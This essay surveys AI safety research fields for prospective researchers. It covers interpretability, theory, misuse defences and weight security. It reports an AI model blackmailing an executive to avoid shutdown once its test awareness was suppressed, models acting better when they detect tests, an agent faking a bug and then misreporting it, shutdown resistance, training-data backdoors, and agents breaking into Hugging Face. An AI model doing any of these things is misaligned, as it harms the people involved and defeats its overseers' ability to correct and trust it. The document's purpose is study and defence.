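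This is a good result because the researchers predicted specific changes in behaviour from a claim about what was happening inside the model. A broader test was disappointing. If the model has one representation of France that many processes use, swapping in China should change its answers about the capital, language and continent all at once. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with countries, months, animals and number words, using 16 kinds of question. Only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures were cases where the original concept barely registered in the lens. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

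The lens also proved useful in a safety test in which an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as the model read the emails. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. In most of the other runs it still refused and gave ethical reasons. The original score of zero therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was, unless removing the directions also disturbed something besides test awareness.

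The lens misses a lot, though. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens reads a part of the activations that accounts for at most 10% of their variation, and routine processing apparently bypasses that part. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it too. If "fraud" appears in the lens while a model is writing a report, that is a good reason to investigate, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that the report is honest.

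Independent checking has at least begun. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the method, includes a small example reproduced on an open model. The safety results are harder for outsiders to repeat because Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models.

### Full reverse engineering or useful tools

Many interpretability researchers originally hoped to explain a whole network, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from the finished software. The field's basic questions still had broad support in January 2025, when *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and more than a dozen other organisations. Three of them, Bilal Chughtai, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, were among those who announced in December that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had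 changed course.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the team's reasons. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress on full reverse engineering. Most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, which is large models reasoning at length and using tools in complex environments. Models had also begun to misbehave in ways that researchers could use to test interpretability tools directly.

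Sparse autoencoders were the main example. The team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. The measure improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or what a smaller error meant. The team learned more from testing autoencoders on specific tasks. Its prediction that a probe built from autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data was largely wrong. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model knows facts about a given person or thing. The team concluded that autoencoders were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

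In another example, Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5 and the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers then weakened the model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a direction, called a steering vector, from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them across the field.

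The pragmatic approach starts with a goal that would help with future systems, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. The researcher then chooses a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that tracks progress toward the goal, and tries the simplest methods first. Researchers can also do open-ended exploration, but the team aims to limit it to two weeks. They then look for a task that would confirm the insight, or move on. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers do this kind of work. Nanda, who leads much of it, told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead.

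Several commenters objected to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. This commenter thought much of the safety field looked like people who "have given up" on solving the problem. Another replied that nearly all progress is piecemeal, and that researchers can greatly reduce the risk without solving alignment from first principles. A third, who had worked on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed the community's deference to a few admired people.

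*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, argues instead that the pragmatic approach compares work on a model's internals with methods that don't require the same extra effort. The projects that survive are therefore those that beat the simple methods on a test, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better.

The team's case against autoencoders is strong because the predictions it made in advance failed. Its case against deeper understanding in general is weaker, because a few disappointing years with one leading technique are weak evidence about techniques nobody has invented. The Jacobian lens, which appeared about seven months after the announcement, came out of a broad question, borrowed from neuroscience, about how models organise information. Its inventors then tried it on safety audits, so both sides can cite it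 as an example.

It also led to a training method that someone looking only at outputs would have had little reason to try. If a model reasons with words it is disposed to say, then training it to say honest things when interrupted might also make it more honest when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 this way, then had it summarise coding sessions in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The score rose back to 0.22 when the researchers removed the directions for words related to ethics and reflection, so the training seems to have worked as they had predicted.

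Much of the disagreement is about what interpretability is for. A partial tool is enough to catch some misbehaviour that other methods miss. But certifying that a model has no hidden aim would require an account of everything in the model that could matter, and no current tool comes close to providing one. Someone who thinks companies will need such a certificate before deploying much more capable systems has reason to keep working towards that full account, even if success is unlikely.

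### What a theoretical result would look like

Theorists want this stronger kind of guarantee. According to 80,000 Hours, they look for properties that a safe algorithm should have, then try to design algorithms that have them or develop ways to check whether an algorithm does. They spend much of their time proving theorems and inventing formal definitions.

Agent foundations studies what goals, beliefs and choices are for an idealised agent, and how such an agent would behave. Shutdown is one of its standard problems. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if someone shuts it down first, and the chance of shutdown is 10%. Disabling the off switch loses it half a point. The agent expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 points if it leaves the switch alone and gets 9.5 if it disables it, so it disables the switch.

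An obvious fix is to award 10 points for being shut down as well. The agent then expects 10 points if it leaves the switch alone, so it has no reason to disable it. But it also has no reason to repair a broken switch, or to build one into any new system it creates. If the designer awards more than 10 points for shutdown, the agent will try to get itself shut down. A successful result would be a rule for assigning points, with a proof that any agent following it accepts shutdown, keeps the switch working and still does its job. Someone would still have to show that the theorem applied to a trained neural network, which isn't given an explicit list of points.

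Another approach is to find heuristic explanations of a model's behaviour and use them to estimate the probability of very rare failures. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate by testing alone would take about three million clean runs. Suppose a model does serious harm only when three internal conditions hold together, and each holds on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which researchers can calculate without observing a failure. But if the second condition holds in half the cases where the first does, the rate is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01, or one in 20,000.

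In "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence", Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed making estimates by assuming that quantities are independent, then revising the estimates if someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Such an estimate is weaker than a proof because a new argument can overturn it. A useful result would be a procedure that estimates a model's failure rate from its weights and a description of its inputs, more accurately than testing could with the same amount of computing.

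Learning theory sets mathematical limits on how wrong a trained system can be. In a textbook case, training picks one rule from a million candidates, and the rule gets all 10,000 training examples right. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is then below (ln 1,000,000 + ln 20) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.17%. A large neural network has so many possible weight settings that the same formula gives a useless limit, far above 100%. The guarantee also covers only examples like those in training, whereas safety researchers worry most about new situations. A result that addressed their concern might apply to an agent that can ask a person for advice before doing anything irreversible, and limit both how much worse the agent does than the best possible policy and how many questions it needs to ask.

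Some researchers want AI systems to come with formal safety specifications. This requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise statement of what must not happen, and a proof that the system meets this requirement. For an AI that runs a chemical plant, the result could be a control program with a computer-checkable proof that the probability of a tank exceeding its pressure limit is less than one in a million per year. The proof holds only for the plant as modeled. Engineers know how to model a pressure tank, but nobody knows how to describe human society, or "do not take control away from people", as precisely, and an AI system that gives advice on everything would need both descriptions.

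### Whether researchers study what is easy to measure

Theorists often complain that empirical researchers choose problems because those problems yield numbers. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, provides some evidence for this. It lists 13 core problems in alignment and the number of research agendas that could address each.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
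| A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| Capable agents tend to seek resources and protect themselves | 8 |
| Agents have reasons to resist shutdown or modification | 6 |
| The plans needed to prevent a catastrophe may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

The pattern fits the complaint only in part. The problem with the most agendas is whether goals carry over to new situations, which researchers can test by running experiments on current models. But the problem with the second most is a superintelligence fooling its supervisors, and no one has a superintelligence to measure. The counts also depend on a list of problems that comes from one school of thought, and some researchers may ignore a problem because they doubt it is real. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* says it mostly captures "legible work on legible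 problems", so it would understate early theoretical work even if plenty existed.

The autoencoder episode is better evidence. By its own account, Google DeepMind's team spent months improving a metric that was easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Proxy tasks are an improvement, but the team recognises that people can over-optimise for them too. For example, a lie detector that catches only open admissions would score perfectly on a poorly designed test but miss a careful liar. Where no good proxy exists yet, the team usually advises waiting until models are capable enough to provide one. That is sensible if dangerous behaviour arrives gradually, but if it arrives suddenly, the problems that matter will be the ones researchers have postponed.

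The usual objection, that theorists have had years to produce something developers can use and have produced very little, is largely fair. Nobody trains frontier models with a solution to the shutdown problem, and one critic of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes in the comments that several of the people who first pursued a fundamental theory no longer think it plausible. Theorists have done better at supplying ideas that others later tested. Debate, for example, began as a theoretical proposal. "Risks from Learned Optimization", which 80,000 Hours lists as an example of theoretical work, described how a model might behave well in training while pursuing a different goal, years before researchers built test models to study this. This record supports having some theorists, but not expecting a theorem to make the next frontier model safe.

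### What AI-written proofs change

This assessment of theory dates from when every proof took a mathematician's time, and that changed quickly in 2026. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems.

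On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is about one group of results for every 11 problems, although a group doesn't necessarily correspond to one problem.

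OpenAI included a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the other results, and they soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) covered the first withdrawals. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two others, and OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 papers are 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum because experts had barely started reading. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain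 errors, possibly serious ones.

People still need to read computer-checked proofs. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a computer-checked version in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mistake is probably harmless here, but a similar one in a safety specification might not be. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement is what people meant, just as a reward may not capture what people meant in the backflip example.

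Making proofs easier to produce should help most where theorists already know what they want to prove. A learning theorist could try hundreds of variations on a guarantee, and an engineer could ask a model to prove that a control program meets its specification. They could do this even with a model they didn't trust, provided they wrote the statement themselves and had a separate program check the proof. Easier proofs would help much less with the shutdown problem, where the hard part is finding the right definitions, or with describing human society precisely enough to prove anything about it.

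Models may come to do some of that earlier work too. Several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this, so it remains a suspicion. Understanding the answers is also a bottleneck. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If nobody understood a safety proof, people would have trouble noticing that it rested on a bad assumption, even if the proof was valid.

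AI-written proofs make theory more tractable, at least for questions that someone has stated precisely. They also weaken the argument against theory from its poor record, since much of that record reflects how slowly a few people could work. But the evidence comes mainly from established fields such as algebra, geometry and number theory, where mathematicians settled the definitions long ago, while alignment theorists mostly haven't settled theirs.

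### Skills for each branch

Interpretability researchers need linear algebra, since activations, probes and features are all vectors, and enough programming to record and change activations while a model runs. They also need to be good at experiments in which no one knows the right answer. Google DeepMind's team values people who consider several explanations, try to disprove their favourite, and can investigate a single strange behaviour until they find its cause. It considers these skills useful well beyond traditional interpretability, for example in auditing models or testing other people's safety methods. Beginners can practise on models that anyone can download, and the public website Neuronpedia has Jacobian lens readings for some of them.

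Theoretical research requires more mathematics and has fewer jobs. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone who could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science is probably a good fit. As of 2023, the Alignment Research Center was one of the few organisations that hired theoretical researchers, and it was open to applicants with no research background. It looked for people who were creative, had a broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, had already thought a lot about alignment, and had experience designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts.

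Those criteria predate models that can prove new theorems in a few hours. Skill at proving theorems probably matters less now, and skill at formalising concepts more. Agent foundations has always depended on formalising concepts, and it suits people who can work for months on a question without knowing whether it is the right one. Work on heuristic explanations and learning theory requires probability, statistics and enough experimental skill to check whether an estimate holds for a real network. People who write formal specifications need experience in software verification, including languages such as Lean, and detailed knowledge of whatever the system will control. They also need to notice when a formal statement differs slightly from what they meant.

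## The case for defending against misuse and attack

A model that does exactly what its developers intend can still contribute to a catastrophe in ways that alignment research alone would not prevent. A user might persuade it to help with a weapon. A foreign intelligence service might steal its weights and train away its refusals. Someone might plant examples in its training data that make it misbehave whenever it sees a particular signal.

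Good test results are also less reassuring when someone is trying to break the system. Passing a set of tests suggests that failures are rare, but an attacker searches for those rare failures and can exploit any they find repeatedly. Researchers in this area therefore care more about how hard it is to make a safeguard fail than about how often it fails.

### An agenda for the wider field

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Only alignment is mainly about the model's own aims. Robustness is a model's ability to behave as intended on unusual or hostile inputs. Monitoring includes spotting malicious use and finding hidden functions in models. For example, someone could secretly train a face-recognition lock to open for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Systemic safety means using machine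 learning to reduce wider risks in how people handle AI systems, including cyberattacks.

The arguments for starting early came largely from the history of engineering. The internet's designers built it as an academic tool, without security in mind, and its defences are still incomplete after decades of patches. Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with a competitor, and 346 people died in two crashes. Accepting these arguments from history does not require any view on superintelligence.

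That was deliberate, because the paper was for academics. Hendrycks later explained in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that many of them would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. In the post, he discusses many of the same areas in terms of existential risk and asks researchers to avoid work that also makes models more capable.

Writing for the whole field can recruit people effective altruists would never reach, but some of those people would have done the work anyway. The same post describes adversarial robustness (robustness against deliberate attack) as already well known among machine learning researchers, which suggests it is less neglected.

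### Why small changes can mislead a model

A linear classifier, one of the simplest models, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a small image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Shifting each input by 0.1, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, raises the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per input, or 1 in total. An image that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5, so the output changes from "no" to "yes" even though each pixel changed by only 0.1.

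Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by about 0.03 (0.001 times the square root of 1,000). This is why a model can work well on a grainy photograph and still be easy to fool on purpose.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that neural networks are so easy to mislead because they respond almost linearly to their inputs, so many small changes add up. With the same limit on each change, the total effect grows with the number of inputs. This is a good intuition, though not literally true of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether a network follows a single linear formula between an image and its altered version, and found that it doesn't. The network switched between linear formulas more often in the attacker's direction than in a random one.

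### Adversarial training and its cost

The standard defence is adversarial training. For each training example, the procedure searches for the small change that raises the loss the most, then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the altered example right. Each step of the search takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step search multiplies the computing needed for training by roughly 11. Adversarial training protects only against the kind of change that the search covers.

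Defenses against attack have improved slowly. Researchers usually measure progress on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reported that the best accuracy under attack had risen from 44% to 71% in six years, and that extra computing improved adversarial training less than it improved ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used 238 training runs to project that, with the methods of the time, matching human robustness on these images would take thousands of years on a leading supercomputer.

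Those figures are dated, because the field has largely moved on to language models. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against machine learning systems, argues that the new problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the old ones. With images, researchers could define a small change exactly by limiting how far each pixel moves. They have no such definition for requests in words, since two sentences can share no words and still make the same request. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned against focusing too heavily on small changes, because a malicious program doesn't need to resemble any particular harmless one as long as it gets past the detector.

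The field also has a poor record of judging its own defences. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers have broken more than 50 defences published at leading conferences by adapting their attacks to each one. The paper predicts that defences for language models will get fewer such checks, because testing them takes far more resources. A new defence that only its inventors have attacked therefore deserves considerable scepticism.

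All this makes building a model that nobody can fool look like a bad career goal, but companies may not need such a model. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it might be practical to defend a system that outsiders can only query, because its owner can limit what attackers see and how often they try. Most current work on misuse has this more modest goal of making attacks slow, expensive and easy to notice.

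### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the information. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone can download such a model and retrain it to answer, and the developer can't recall the copies.

Data filtering removes dangerous material from a model's training data. To find out how well this works, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They tried to filter out biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, rather than real weapons information. The filters compared every document with a list of suspicious terms, and about 92% passed without further checks. The strictest filter removed the other 8%. A milder one sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier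 and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the stricter of two tests of the target knowledge, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 more training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted this throughout, and the researchers reported that filtering outperformed safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten.

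On the public multiple-choice test the team started from, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing at random among four options would score 25%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Otherwise, a model with no relevant knowledge might have looked dangerous.

Filtering has three serious limits. First, O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, although they think an attacker would find it hard to obtain good training material. Second, the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model that can search the web may be able to look up what was removed. Third, filtering seems to work for facts but not for tendencies, which means it is not much of an answer to misalignment. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found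 that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

The second limit is useful to companies that keep their weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter sensitive biology out of a model, then give verified users, such as vaccine researchers, a version with access to a separate database of that information.

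*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, so that harmless text is kept even when a few sensitive words appear in it. The filter targeted medicine and tried to keep general biology. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights, on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Matching a model trained on data filtered by document took about 1/30. The token-filtered models also scored around chance on medical exam questions, and the researchers could still train them to refuse medical requests properly.

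The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging, but 1.8 billion weights is tiny by frontier standards, and the trend may not continue in larger models. The choice of medicine also shows a drawback of filtering, since a developer that removed too much would make the model safer but much less useful to a doctor. Deciding what to remove requires biologists as well as engineers.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

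Unlearning would be more convenient, since a developer could apply it to a finished model instead of training a new one. One method, circuit breaking, retrains a model to scramble its internal activations on dangerous topics and keep them unchanged on others.

In ordinary tests by O'Brien and colleagues, training a model to suppress dangerous knowledge it had already learned worked about as well as filtering. It even stopped models from using dangerous passages in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, with no biology in it, quickly undid the effect. The usual explanation is that training after the fact mostly hides knowledge behind a thin layer of new behaviour, which more training wears away. Rathi and Radford likewise conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

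That makes unlearning a poor choice for a model whose weights are public. It may still be worthwhile for a company that controls all access to its model, or alongside filtering. In the experiments, unlearning and filtering together resisted a wider range of attacks than either did alone.

### Classifiers, false alarms and layers

A company that keeps its model's weights private can also use one classifier to check each request before it reaches the model and another to check each answer before it reaches the user. Either classifier can block the exchange. When the company learns of a new attack, it can update the classifiers within days, without retraining the model.

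False alarms limit what classifiers can do. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of malicious requests but also flags 1% of innocent ones. In ten million requests, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 100,000, so more than 99.9% of its alarms would be false. Blocking every flagged request would annoy users, and reviewing each one would exhaust staff. Hendrycks and colleagues called this problem alarm fatigue, and it is a reason to want a very low rate of false alarms, even if the classifier then misses some attacks.

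*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations give the share of attacks a defence stopped but not how often it blocked legitimate behaviour. A defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also blocks 40% of normal use.

Since no safeguard is good enough alone, developers combine them. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and someone makes 1,000 attempts. The first misses 100. If the second is as likely to stop those 100 as any other attacks, it misses 10 of them, and 1% of all attempts succeed. If it misses half of the 100, 50 attempts succeed, or 5%. If both safeguards miss the same attacks, all 100 succeed, and the second adds no protection.

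It is a strong assumption that safeguards fail independently, because two classifiers trained on similar examples will tend to miss similar attacks, and attackers choose their attempts with the defences in mind. The assumption failed in tests by O'Brien and colleagues. Filtering and circuit breaking covered each other's weaknesses against single attacks, but no combination they tested held when they retrained a model and also supplied it with relevant text. Combining safeguards that fail for different reasons, such as a filter on the training data and an identity check on the user, makes more sense than adding a third classifier.

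Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So a developer also has to notice repeated failed attempts and close the attacker's account.

### What the laboratory trial found

All these safeguards cost money and inconvenience honest users, so their value depends on how much danger they prevent. Models do very well on written biology tests, but making a pathogen is physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with that work.

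Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

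| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. But people with AI models got further through the procedures on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

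This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It also suggests that people who relied on written tests had expected too much. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed beforehand predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

The result of Hong and colleagues' trial is not evidence that AI makes no difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success on the core tasks. It could easily have missed an effect large enough to worry about. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the trial is weak evidence about whether anyone could do the whole thing without that help. It also didn't test trained biologists, who are better able to notice when a model is wrong.

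The models tested are now more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. Judging by these results, misuse by novices was probably a modest problem in 2025, but someone needs to repeat the trial with current models and more participants. That would be valuable work for a person who can run careful experiments.

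### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, identity checks and account bans. The only safeguards left are those built into the weights, such as refusal training, which is easy to undo. Lahav and Nevo argue in *The AI Security Landscape* that security is therefore a precondition of safety, because attackers can otherwise bypass the safety measures.

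Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, set out an agenda for the field, based on advice from more than 20 experts who rated possible projects. The authors come from RAND, a policy research organisation, the security company Irregular and several other organisations. Their definition of AI security includes protecting weights, using AI to improve ordinary cyber defence, and containing AI agents that might be malicious. These are the priorities closest to machine learning and computer engineering:

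| Priority | What researchers would develop |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Hardware that protects weights, code and data while a model is running |
| Tamper-proof weight module | A specialised device that holds the weights and resists theft or misuse |
| Agent permissions | Detailed limits on what an agent may do to outside systems, with records that people can audit |
| Formal verification | Provable barriers to specific actions, such as copying the weights out |
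| Models that attack their hosts | Threat models and tests for an AI system attacking the computers that run it |
| Secure code generation | AI techniques for writing software with fewer security flaws |

Much of the rest is work for governments, such as a US strategy to deter other states from stealing weights. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies and could profit from several of the recommendations. They disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check the conclusions for signs of bias.

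For effective altruists considering this work, protection against the most capable attackers is more neglected than everyday corporate security. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to protect models that cost billions of dollars, but those reasons extend only to losses they would bear themselves, and a stolen model could harm everyone. Gekker and colleagues say that some defences against foreign governments cost more than any single company can justify, so they want public investment.

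A different limitation is that security keeps a model under its owner's control but doesn't stop the owner from misusing it, and more money won't fix that.

On the other hand, strict permissions and isolated computers make it harder both for a thief to get in and for a misaligned model to get out. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did what security engineers try to stop any intruder from doing, and it made little difference to Hugging Face that the intruder was software. Someone unsure whether misuse or misalignment is the greater danger could choose security work because it helps protect against both.

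### People who know both fields

The evidence for a shortage of people who understand both security and machine learning is mostly indirect but fairly persuasive. Each field has habits that fail in the other. Security engineers are used to finding a flaw and patching it, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that short code patches can't make a neural network free of errors. Machine learning researchers are used to scoring a method on a fixed test, which fails when an opponent can change tactics, as the 50 broken defences show.

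Some projects need expertise in both machine learning and security. Gekker and colleagues want protections for weights and data that barely slow training, because researchers will resist anything that slows it much. Designing these protections requires knowledge of how a training run moves data between thousands of chips and how an intruder would exploit that. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* describes a similar gap between policy organisations such as RAND, which identify goals like securing weights, and the companies that have to turn those goals into something usable. It calls for more people to break these problems down and find out what is feasible.

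A security engineer who wants to move into the field should learn how developers train, fine-tune and serve models, ideally by doing so with a small model. A machine learning researcher has to learn threat modelling, which means specifying who the attacker is, what they can access and how they will respond once they know about the defence. Hardware specialists are useful too, since confidential computing depends on chip design. Robustness and data filtering are the easiest areas for a newcomer to practise. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, and Rathi and Radford trained most of theirs on two processors. However, anyone working with biological data should expect restrictions on what they can obtain and publish.

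## The case for problems among many systems and institutions

Even if developers solved every problem described so far, so that each model did what its owner wanted and no one could steal it, many such models could still cause a catastrophe together. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) argued that people worried about AI were paying too little attention to this risk. He had recently spent two years on a research agenda called ARCHES (AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety) and wanted to help students and researchers choose a field.

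### Why aligning one system with one person is not enough

Critch sorts research by how many people (none, one or many) and how many AI systems (one or many) are involved in the simplest situation it applies to. He says most alignment research deals with one person and one system, such as a user and an assistant. A town deciding how a shared system should behave is a case of many people and one system. A market where thousands of companies' AI agents trade involves many of both, and he thinks the existential risks hardest to resolve come from interactions like these.

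He also expected companies to do much of the one-to-one work anyway, because an assistant that misunderstands its customers or fails whenever conditions change doesn't sell. He thought extra alignment research would mostly lead companies to release products sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties.

Success would create a new problem, because a company that could align a powerful system with any customer would face economic and political pressure to sell it widely. Critch predicted that the world would become harder to understand and soon change too quickly for people to monitor. Algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account, under rules that nobody had yet worked out. He thought leaving those rules to future AI systems was a terrible idea, because people who hadn't studied the questions themselves couldn't tell whether the systems' answers were reasonable.

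### Showing what governments can demand

Critch thinks technical research can help mainly by showing that future demands on AI companies are feasible. Legislators are reluctant to require something that looks impossible. A company can easily argue that a demand is unreasonable if the necessary technique is ten years of research away, but less easily if it is one year away or already exists. Researchers who anticipate a demand and publish honest solutions, even partial ones, therefore make it easier for a government to impose that demand.

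His model was the pharmaceutical industry. A company that wants to make synthetic viruses must be certified, follow standard safety protocols and accept outside audits. In 2020, no similar requirements applied to a company developing a dangerous AI system in private.

Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, replied in the comments that a lack of technology wasn't holding up oversight. Companies that sell diagnostic equipment containing AI already have to document how they developed it, and a regulator can keep it off the market. Governments could require the same of AI companies without any new research. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, pointed out that demands for regulation can be unjust or useless, as when established companies influence a regulator to keep competitors out.

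Both objections are fair, and they limit the scope of Critch's argument without refuting it. His approach matters most for demands that nobody knows how to meet yet, such as evidence that a model has no hidden aim, and adds little where an audit of the paperwork would be enough.

### Ten areas and their scores

Critch scored each of ten research areas out of 10 on how much contributions to it help prevent an existential catastrophe, how much working in it teaches a researcher about that problem, and how neglected it is. He measures neglect by how far technical progress falls short of what is needed, so a fashionable area can still be neglected. He calls the scores "entirely subjective".

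| Area | People / AI systems | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | None / one | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Agent foundations | None / one | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | None / many | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
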